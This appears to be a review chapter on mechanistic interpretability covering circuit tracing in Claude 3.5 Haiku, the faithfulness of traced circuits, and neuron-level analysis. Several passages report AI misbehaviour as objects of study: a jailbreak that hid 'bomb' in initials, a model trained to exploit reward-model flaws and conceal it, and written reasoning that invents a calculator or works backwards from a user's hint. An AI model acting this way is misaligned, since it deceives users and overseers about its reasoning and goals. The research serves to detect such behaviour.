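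Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the position at which models use the rhyme. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested, a linear probe could read the coming rhyme from the activation at the newline token. When they replaced that activation with one from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models instead relied on the rhyme word itself throughout. In Gemma, five attention heads accounted for most of the effect.

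The estimate for Gemma is rough, because it comes from five pairs of prompts. The experiment also moved only a rhyme sound, so it does not show that Gemma had chosen a particular word or wrote its line to fit one. Evidently, not every large language model plans the way Claude 3.5 Haiku does, and size alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma.

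### Adding by two routes

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel routes. One estimates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit of the sum. A "lookup table" feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

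Lindsey and colleagues worked out what such features respond to by recording their activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They also found the 6-and-9 feature active in text that contains no visible sum, such as when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence for their interpretation, because the last digit changed to the one it implies, in a setting far removed from the original prompt.

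When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph contained no such procedure. A model learns to describe arithmetic from people's explanations but learns to do arithmetic separately, so its description may not match its method.

The lookup table may partly result from the method. In their joint report with other organisations, Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, much as the small modular-addition networks do with a circle. Transcoders can "shatter" such a shape into separate features, each covering a few combinations of numbers. The features can then predict individual answers correctly while obscuring the more compact rule.

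According to the joint report, the AI company Goodfire used attribution graphs to revisit how GPT-2 compares numbers, a behaviour that researchers had earlier traced through whole heads and layers. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports that Goodfire's best cross-layer transcoder reached 59% token accuracy, in line with Anthropic's results.

### Concepts shared between languages

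Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs had the same main parts. One group of features represented the idea of an opposite and another represented smallness, in both cases largely independently of language, while a third group tracked which language to answer in. The researchers then replaced each part separately:

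| Part replaced | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The operation | "synonym" instead of "opposite" | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| The word | "hot" instead of "small" | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| The language | features for another language | the same answer in the other language |

The first two rows are the most informative because the replacement features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. However, the synonym swap needed six times the features' normal strength. English remained the default in some respects, since the shared features for "large" promoted English words directly, but French and Chinese words more through additional language-specific features.

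To see how general this was, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs about many topics with those active on their translations. The features overlapped most in the middle layers. They overlapped more in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

Models might share features between languages because English dominates their training data and the others are fitted around it. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models on five languages, with the share of English ranging from 90% to 20%, and one model on no English at all. They gave each feature f a score based on the entropy

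H(f) = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_5 log p_5)

where p_1 to p_5 are the shares of the feature's active passages that are in each language. Dividing by log 5 gives a score from 0 to 1. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one active equally in two scores 0.43, and one active equally in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score rose from the early layers to the middle ones and then fell again, even without English. The shared features therefore do not depend on English. They may depend on depth, since a four-layer model did not show this pattern. Swapping the language features in the late layers made words in the target language much more likely, but getting the right word usually took further adjustments. Harrasse and colleagues trained models with at most 178 million weights, but they saw the same rise and fall in Llama 3.2 1B.

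Their graphs also suggest why a model with shared features can still do worse in some languages. Although the tokenizer was trained on balanced data, it often split Arabic words into small fragments, so the model's first few layers had to reassemble the words before processing them further.

### Declining to answer

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku responds that it has no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this response to "can't answer" features. Features for the chat format activate these directly, whatever the question, so the model declines by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball".

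The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing those features in the question about Jordan sometimes made the model express uncertainty.

The same circuit may also explain one real hallucination. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The familiar name seems to have switched off the default even though the model could not name a paper by Karpathy.

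Some results did not fit this explanation. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions worked only at strengths far above normal. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also examined only one naturally occurring hallucination in this detail, so their study does not show that most hallucinations arise this way.

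A study of a jailbreak shows how a refusal can come too late. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words, and the model spelled the word out and began to comply before it refused. The graph shows separate features promoting each letter, but none that combined the letters into the idea of a bomb. Even after the model had written the word, its features for harmful requests stayed almost inactive until it had written that it was explaining how to make a bomb. When the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature at the spelled-out word, the model could refuse at once. Graphs leave out inactive features, so this one did not show why the refusal failed to start. The researchers had to find the likely cause by comparing the graph with one for a direct request.

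### Written reasoning and internal steps

Language models often write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples of this text with their graphs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as it had written. For the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it was using a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

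In the third text, the model again needed this cosine, which it then had to multiply by 5. This time the user mentioned getting 4 as the final answer. The graph shows that the model worked backwards from this hint, dividing 4 by 5 and writing 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved this value away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the written steps consistently led to those answers instead. Wrong hints did not have this effect on the square-root problem, which the model could solve.

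The researchers chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, so the experiment does not show that graphs can uncover misleading reasoning nobody suspects. The graph also does not show why the model attended to the hint.

They took the same approach to a model that another Anthropic team had given a hidden goal. That model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to avoid revealing that it did so. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short chats the researchers tried, but in only one of the same texts without the chat format. One supposed flaw was a preference for poems that end with extra verses about the poem itself. Suppressing the features related to such flaws reduced the probability of these verses from about 48% to 12%. Here too, the researchers knew about the goal before they started.

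A model can also take sensible steps that it doesn't write down. In one example, the model read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and several other symptoms, and suggested asking about disturbed vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never named it. When researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder that it had also represented as a possible diagnosis.

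### Counting characters along a curve

Many texts in a model's training data, such as old emails and computer code, have lines of limited width. To continue them correctly, the model must predict where each line breaks, but its input consists of tokens, without character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, counting the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model correctly starts a new line.

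The attribution graph contained features for the number of characters so far, the width of earlier lines and the number of characters left. Ten features covered the count so far. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually about two were active at once. This overlap suggested that the features marked positions along a continuous line, so the researchers averaged the residual stream for every count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance.

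A simplified example shows what the model gains from a curve. An attention head compares two representations by a dot product. If the count and the line width were plain numbers, the result would be proportional to their product, which keeps growing as the line gets longer and has no peak near the end of the line. Now place each number c on a circle at an angle of 2c degrees. The dot product of a count i and a width k is then

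score = cos(2(i − k)°)

which is highest when they are equal. If the head first rotates the count by 16 degrees, the score is highest when i + 8 = k, or when eight characters remain. For a count of 42 and a width of 50 it is exactly 1. But it is still 0.98 for a count of 37, so a circle gives only a blurred signal. A curve that bends through more dimensions keeps nearby counts further apart, which sharpens the peak.

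Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that do this kind of rotation. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the combined output of several heads distinguishes the two cases. In later layers, the number of characters left and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

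The researchers tested the account in several ways. Removing the six-dimensional count from an early layer had a large effect on prediction only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count in the "aluminum" example with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. They also used the mechanism to cause a new error. Some counting heads attend to the symbols "@@", which act as a marker in listings of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Of the 180 other character pairs they inserted, most had only moderate effects, and most of the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were also associated with code.

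This study refines the idea that features are directions. The directions of the ten features lie along one curve, much as the weekdays in GPT-2 lie on a circle, and Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The description in terms of features is accurate but needlessly complicated, because it splits a single rotation into many separate connections. The researchers call the extra work a "complexity tax".

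The features still helped the team find the curve. The team had first tried to explain the behaviour with only probes and activation patching, but made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. This is some of the better evidence that dictionaries can help researchers discover things they would otherwise miss. Dictionaries of different sizes also divided the curve at similar places, although some features split further by line width. The division was therefore less arbitrary here than one might expect from the disagreement between dictionaries elsewhere.

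T-Tech's follow-up on open models, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. T-Tech also recovered features for position in a line, but automatically written labels for these features often missed their role in counting.

### Wrong answers under harmful intent

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for November 2025 presents preliminary work on a behaviour called harm pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that reliably recognised the correct option and chose the other would have scored near zero.

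In the harmful context, a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, which suggests that the context doesn't usually change which option the model represents as correct. But the attention heads that normally select the right option often attended to the wrong one, which suggests that the mistake doesn't come from a later layer reversing their choice.

The evidence supported the third explanation, that refusal features interfere with these heads. Using the query-key method described earlier, the researchers found a feature that is active when the model declines a request and offers an alternative. When this feature was on the query side and features for harmful content were on the key side, their interaction lowered attention scores. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random feature pairs. It counteracted the higher attention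 score that the correct answer normally receives, so the two options had similar scores. Steering against this single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%.

This account is incomplete. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably help, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suspect that the model assesses harm through many features spread over several layers. The base model, before it was tuned to act as an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. The researchers do not know whether the later training created the mechanism or extended an existing one to these questions.

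In this case, the model represented the correct answer without giving it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, studied this separation between what a model represents and what it outputs in two small open models. They built attribution graphs that explain a concept probe's score instead of the next token. When they switched off the features in Gemma 2 2B that appeared only in the toxicity graph, the toxicity score fell from about 103 to 41, but the next token never changed. Switching off the features that appeared only in the ordinary next-token graph always changed the next token and left the score almost the same. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where switching off the features that appeared only in the concept's graph also changed a quarter of the next tokens. An ordinary attribution graph can therefore miss a concept that the model has detected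 but has not used to choose its next token.

### How far the explanations reach

Of the four grades of understanding, most of these results reach the one that explains a single answer. The graphs for the Karpathy error and the invented cosine each describe how the model handled one prompt, and the interventions show that some of the named features mattered for that prompt. The *Polymer* citation shows that part of the addition mechanism is more general, but the researchers do not know how the model recognises in so many settings that it needs to add.

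The work on harm pressure comes closer to explaining a behaviour across inputs, since one intervention worked on nearly all of the 129 questions, but the behaviour is narrow and the evidence comes from a single model. The line-length study comes closest. It covers line widths from 15 to 150 characters, traces the computation from the embeddings to the line break, and led the researchers to an error they could produce on purpose. But Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens.

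## Does a traced circuit show what the model really does?

Attribution graphs describe a substitute for the model, and researchers have tested only parts of them by intervening on the model itself. Researchers can judge whether a circuit is faithful by checking whether it reproduces the model's output, predicts the effects of interventions, and matches the steps the model takes. The output is the easiest to check, but researchers most want to know the steps.

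A tiny network shows how an explanation can predict every output correctly but get the steps wrong. The network has two inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR function). Neuron u computes "a or b", neuron v computes "a and b", and the output is u − v. Suppose a researcher proposes a different algorithm, which checks for "a without b" and for "b without a" and outputs 1 if either holds, and believes that u does the first check.

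| a | b | u (a or b) | v (a and b) | a without b | b without a | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proposal gives the correct output on all four inputs, but switching off u exposes a mistake in it if the researcher tests the right input. When only a is 1, the output falls to 0, as the proposal predicts. The output also falls to 0 when only b is 1, but there the proposal predicts no change.

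### How closely the substitute matches the model

Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50% match between Anthropic's 18-layer model and its replacement model only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This leaves out the most predictable text, where the two would presumably agree more often. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model but 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the subject of most of the case studies, so Haiku's replacement model probably matches the original less closely.

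Error nodes guarantee that an attribution graph gives the right output, so it matters how much of the graph depends on them. Ameisen and colleagues measure this in two ways. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output through features.

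For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With ordinary transcoders, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was 0.37. Longer routes explain much of the lower replacement score. If features supply 80% of the input at every step, they account for 64% of a two-step route (0.8 × 0.8) and 41% of a four-step route.

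Pruning the graph removes more of the explanation. On a prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to the default 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. In one of the worst cases, a user wrote in scrambled capital letters to ask for malware, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

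The graphs predicted the effects of interventions better over short distances. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured how much later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked every effect correctly. They then made identical changes in the original model and the corrected substitute, and compared the responses at each later layer. The responses pointed in similar directions one layer on, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies compounded with each layer after that. The sizes of the effects diverged most, and larger dictionaries made this worse. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is responsible.

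### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders shorten graphs, but they can also remove real steps. On the prompt about Copenhagen, the graph from ordinary transcoders shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph omits this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues write that if the exchange also happens in the model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful.

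Researchers have since demonstrated the problem in a toy network whose algorithm they knew, because they had set its weights by hand. Its four inputs, a, b, c and d, are each +1 or −1, and it reports whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Neuron e is 1 only when a is +1 and b is −1, and the others work in the same way. The second layer has one neuron:

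i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If both pairs differ, the sum of the four neurons is 2 and i is 1. Otherwise i is 0.

A cross-layer transcoder can produce i without the second step. For example, a feature that computes ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) directly from the inputs is 1 for one of the 16 possible inputs and 0 for the rest. The answer is "yes" for four inputs, so four such features add up to exactly i. They can all be in the first layer and write directly to the second layer's output.

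The trained transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features ever became active, so it represented a two-step algorithm as a lookup table. Ordinary transcoders recovered the second step. An intervention also distinguishes the algorithm from the lookup table. If the second layer is prevented from reading e, f, g and h, the network no longer gets the right answer, but the lookup table's answer does not depend on them.

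The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because it grows with a feature's strength multiplied by the combined length of all the directions the feature writes, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. A feature that writes a direction of length 1 at each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features that each write one of those directions have a total of 2. Over ten layers, the totals are about 3.2 and 10. The advantage is even larger in practice because the penalty levels off for strong features. If both versions reconstruct the activations equally well, training favours the one with fewer steps. The obvious remedy is to penalise each layer separately, but in an informal trial on Qwen 3 models this made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers.

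The evidence from real language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true algorithms. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained the same way did not show this imbalance.

The two methods also gave different accounts of how Gemma 2 2B recalls the word "sell" in a common software licence. The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation, with the words of the licence leading almost directly to the answer. The ordinary graph also contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. When the researchers steered against those features, the model predicted "selling" instead, and the same steering had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is good evidence that the model has a general mechanism that the cross-layer graph left out, although it doesn't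 show that the rest of the ordinary graph is right.

### Goodfire's check against a known mechanism

A better test for real models is to trace a behaviour that researchers have already explained by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that promote endings above the starting year and suppress those below it, whatever that year is.

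The new graph led to features that become active just before large numbers, as one would hope. But the effect of the most influential one hardly changed with the starting year. It promoted endings above 60 in every case, so for a war that began in 1790 it could promote 62, which is too low. Other features were too narrow. One contributed only when the starting year ended in a number from 6 to 14, and another only when it ended in 11. Together these look more like a list of special cases than a comparison. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers.

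Goodfire's researchers also found a feature that the earlier work had not reported. It promotes even endings after odd starting years, and it is also active on the "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the method. Goodfire chose its features from a graph of one prompt, whereas the original study combined many prompts, which would have filtered out features that matter only for 1711. The measure of what each feature promotes also ignores the feature's effects through other features. Even so, someone with only this graph would have found the right part of the model and some of what the computation uses, but probably not the simple rule.

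### Many circuits for one behaviour

These checks assume there is one correct circuit to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. The paper examined whether explanations are identifiable, as a quantity in statistics is when the data allow only one value for it.

One XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons had many valid explanations. In it, 85 different circuits each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and the neurons of each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. They tested each match by swapping in the value of a step from another input, both in the algorithm and in the neurons, and checking that the outputs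 still agreed. The two algorithms had 159 perfect matches in total, so even a full set of these interventions did not single out one algorithm.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers of their small networks from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, at least up to four. Language models are much larger but also have much more to learn, so these results don't show how ambiguous their circuits are.

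Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. They used a standard task in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. Each circuit got every example right with all other edges set to zero. Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

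The test was lenient, however. A circuit only had to make one name more likely than another, so guessing would score 50%, and a circuit of three edges scored 86.7%. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared this requirement with a stricter one, matching the model's probabilities for all possible tokens. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their edges under the lenient requirement and 34% under the strict one, so the stricter requirement narrows the range of circuits that pass but still allows very different ones.

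Two circuits can have different edges and still implement the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits for rare tokens were larger, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The circuits looked specialised because the search selects from interchangeable edges and does not always select the same ones.

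Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of scoring circuits hid this. The method keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Keeping only the selected connections lowered accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

A single circuit can also hide differences in how the model handles different prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods average over all the examples of a task and return one circuit, without checking that the model treats the examples alike. For example, when Chen and colleagues excluded the edges of the three-edge circuit in GPT-2, they could not find a good circuit for the whole task, but after separating the prompts by the order of the two names, they found a good circuit without those edges for each order.

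The circuits that Chen and colleagues found affect the model's behaviour, but each is one of many that can support it. The researchers do not conclude from this that circuit discovery is useless. The existence of alternatives matters less to someone who wants to change the behaviour than to someone who wants to know how the model normally produces it.

### The dead-salmon critique

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because it ran so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this lesson to neural networks. Its own demonstration uses a simple analysis of a language model with random weights, and finds internal signals of whether a film review is positive.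 Dictionaries and circuit discovery can produce similarly convincing results on random networks.

A standard statistical correction would remove the false signals in that demonstration. The paper's deeper concern is that many questions in interpretability have no unique answer, for two reasons. One is *underspecification*, which affects probes and dictionaries and means that many models of the data predict equally well. The other is *overdetermination* in circuits, where the network contains several routes that can each produce the behaviour on their own.

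The proposed framework treats an explanation as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the network. Its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where e is the explanation and D measures how far apart two answers are. In the XOR example, if the only questions are about outputs, both algorithms have an error of zero. The question "what happens if u is off and only b is 1?" gives the wrong algorithm an error. Overdetermination therefore calls for more varied interventions, while the remedy for underspecification is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example only simple ones.

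*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers state exactly what they are explaining, report how much the result varies between runs and datasets, and present every explanation that fits. They should also apply the same method to a network that cannot contain the mechanism, such as a copy with random weights. Twenty such copies can be enough. If the real network scores higher than all of them, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/21, or about 4.8%, just under the usual threshold of 5%. These measures would not settle which explanation is right when several fit, but they would make it harder to mistake an arbitrary one for a discovery.

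### Benchmarks and known answers

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) present in *MIB*, compares methods on common tasks. Its basic score for a circuit C in a model N is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer and ∅ is the model with every component replaced by its value from a contrasting prompt. A score of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model. Mueller and colleagues call this faithfulness, but it concerns only the output. To avoid depending on one circuit size, they measure how far f is from 1 at sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges and combine the results into a distance, where 0 is best.

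They also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the task with two names, which allowed them to check the edges directly. The last column of the table shows how well each method told true edges from false ones:

| Method | Distance from GPT-2's output (0 is best) | Finding the known circuit (AUROC, 1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.28 |
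| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged between two inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged between two sets of activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Four methods were almost equally good at reproducing GPT-2's output but differed greatly at finding the known circuit in a different model. Exact patching was best at reproducing the output but worse than random at finding the circuit's edges. This shows that a good output score on one model is a poor guide to whether a method finds the right edges in another, but it doesn't prove that exact patching finds the wrong edges in GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly on the edges because it was slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because testing edges separately misses their joint effects.

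The second part of the benchmark tests whether a model carries out a proposed step. To test the hypothesis that models add by carrying the one, researchers run the model on "17+25=" and replace the activations thought to hold the carry with those from "30+47=", where nothing is carried. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. With a supervised method for finding the right activations, these swaps gave the predicted answer at most 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma 2 2B. Swaps testing a hypothesis about how models pick an option in multiple-choice questions gave the predicted answer up to 99% of the time. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than individual entries of the activations for locating such steps.

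Later entries improved on these results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects helped locate circuits, and non-linear methods were substantially better at locating steps. The gain from non-linear methods calls for caution, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a flexible enough method can make a hypothesis pass even when the network does not implement it.

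Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a newer test with a known answer, training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The model had to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Before looking for circuits, they confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different components for the two rules. Their methods then detected the difference in all six. This makes their finding about common and rare tokens more convincing, since the same tests could have revealed separate mechanisms.

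### What defenders reply

Ameisen and colleagues present attribution graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the original model. On this view, a poor match rate or a large share of error nodes limits how many good hypotheses a graph yields, but does not count against one that an intervention has confirmed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts part of this defence, since it exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands, but not the experiments meant to confirm the hypotheses.

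Those experiments have been fairly easy to pass. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. They also tried the change at different layers and used the layer where it had the largest effect. They acknowledge that their graphs make much more detailed predictions than these tests can check.

Another reply is that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. Such an explanation is enough for someone who only needs to predict or control a model, but not for an auditor who needs to know whether the model worked out an answer or remembered it, the point on which the two graphs of the software licence disagreed.

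An intervention is most informative when rival explanations predict different results. One example is replacing Texas features with California ones, which changed Claude's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

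## Are neurons or weights better units than learned features?

Most doubts about traced circuits arise because researchers study a substitute for the model instead of the model itself. They would not need a substitute if they could interpret the model's own neurons, but the field largely gave up on neurons because so many of them respond to unrelated things, which the superposition hypothesis seemed to explain. In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme argued that the field had given up too soon. Others avoid both neurons and learned features and work with the weights, either by splitting a trained model's weights into simple pieces or by training a model with very few weights.

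### Rereading the old evidence

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that convinced them of superposition. The essay partly retracts earlier work by Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made famous the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The essay offers a simpler account of that neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share. If so, the neuron detects a single feature that happens to occur in both human categories. This can be tested, since the neuron should also respond to V shapes found elsewhere.

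*Zoom In* also described a car feature that the next layer spread over neurons for dogs. For this to be superposition, some later neuron must also pick out the particular combination of dog neurons that means "car". Otherwise, the network has not stored anything. Cammarata reports that no later neuron does this, has never seen another such circuit, and knows of no other published example.

The last layer of InceptionV1 was harder to explain away, because almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse than it was. Later architectural changes, introduced to help deep layers learn, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This is the best evidence in the essay because model size and training data, the obvious alternative explanations, stayed the same.

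Cammarata also trained versions of the network over a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser neurons, with one covering many kinds of car where a larger network had a separate neuron for each. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run out of neurons, the small versions would be expected to do this most, but they did not.

Most of the remaining polysemanticity follows a pattern that Cammarata calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something related, and then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would see "iy" and "do it yourself" as unrelated triggers, but following the neuron through training reveals that "diy" connects them.

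If neurons acquire their meanings in small steps, a researcher can use a neuron's first meaning as a clue to its second, which wouldn't work if the network packed concepts into a neuron only because they rarely occur together. In the standard example, a neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and it is less obvious what chain of steps could link these.

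### What a neuron pole is

Cammarata reports from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

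A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The simplest neurons use ReLU and can only be zero or positive, but most current language models use a type called SwiGLU, which multiplies two weighted sums:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the list of numbers that the neuron reads from the residual stream, and g and u are two lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps very negative ones close to zero. The first factor acts as a gate. If g · x is 4, SiLU gives 3.93 and the gate is open. The second factor then sets the sign. If u · x is 2, the activation is 7.86, and if u · x is −2, it is −7.86.

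The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations move the stream in opposite directions. These can have quite different effects, so it is reasonable to describe them separately.

Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the headline figure more favourable. A neuron with one job at each pole counts as two poles with one job each, although it would have counted as polysemantic in an older study. If poles were independent, 90% of poles having a single main job would mean that only 81% of neurons have one at both poles. The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, tools and units of counting, and the two figures alone do not show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

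### Which activations matter

In November, Cammarata's colleagues followed with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model is divided into many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The paper sets out three ways in which neurons could be unusable as units. They might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to a range of inputs that no short description covers, or it might be impossible to describe them precisely enough to predict their behavior.

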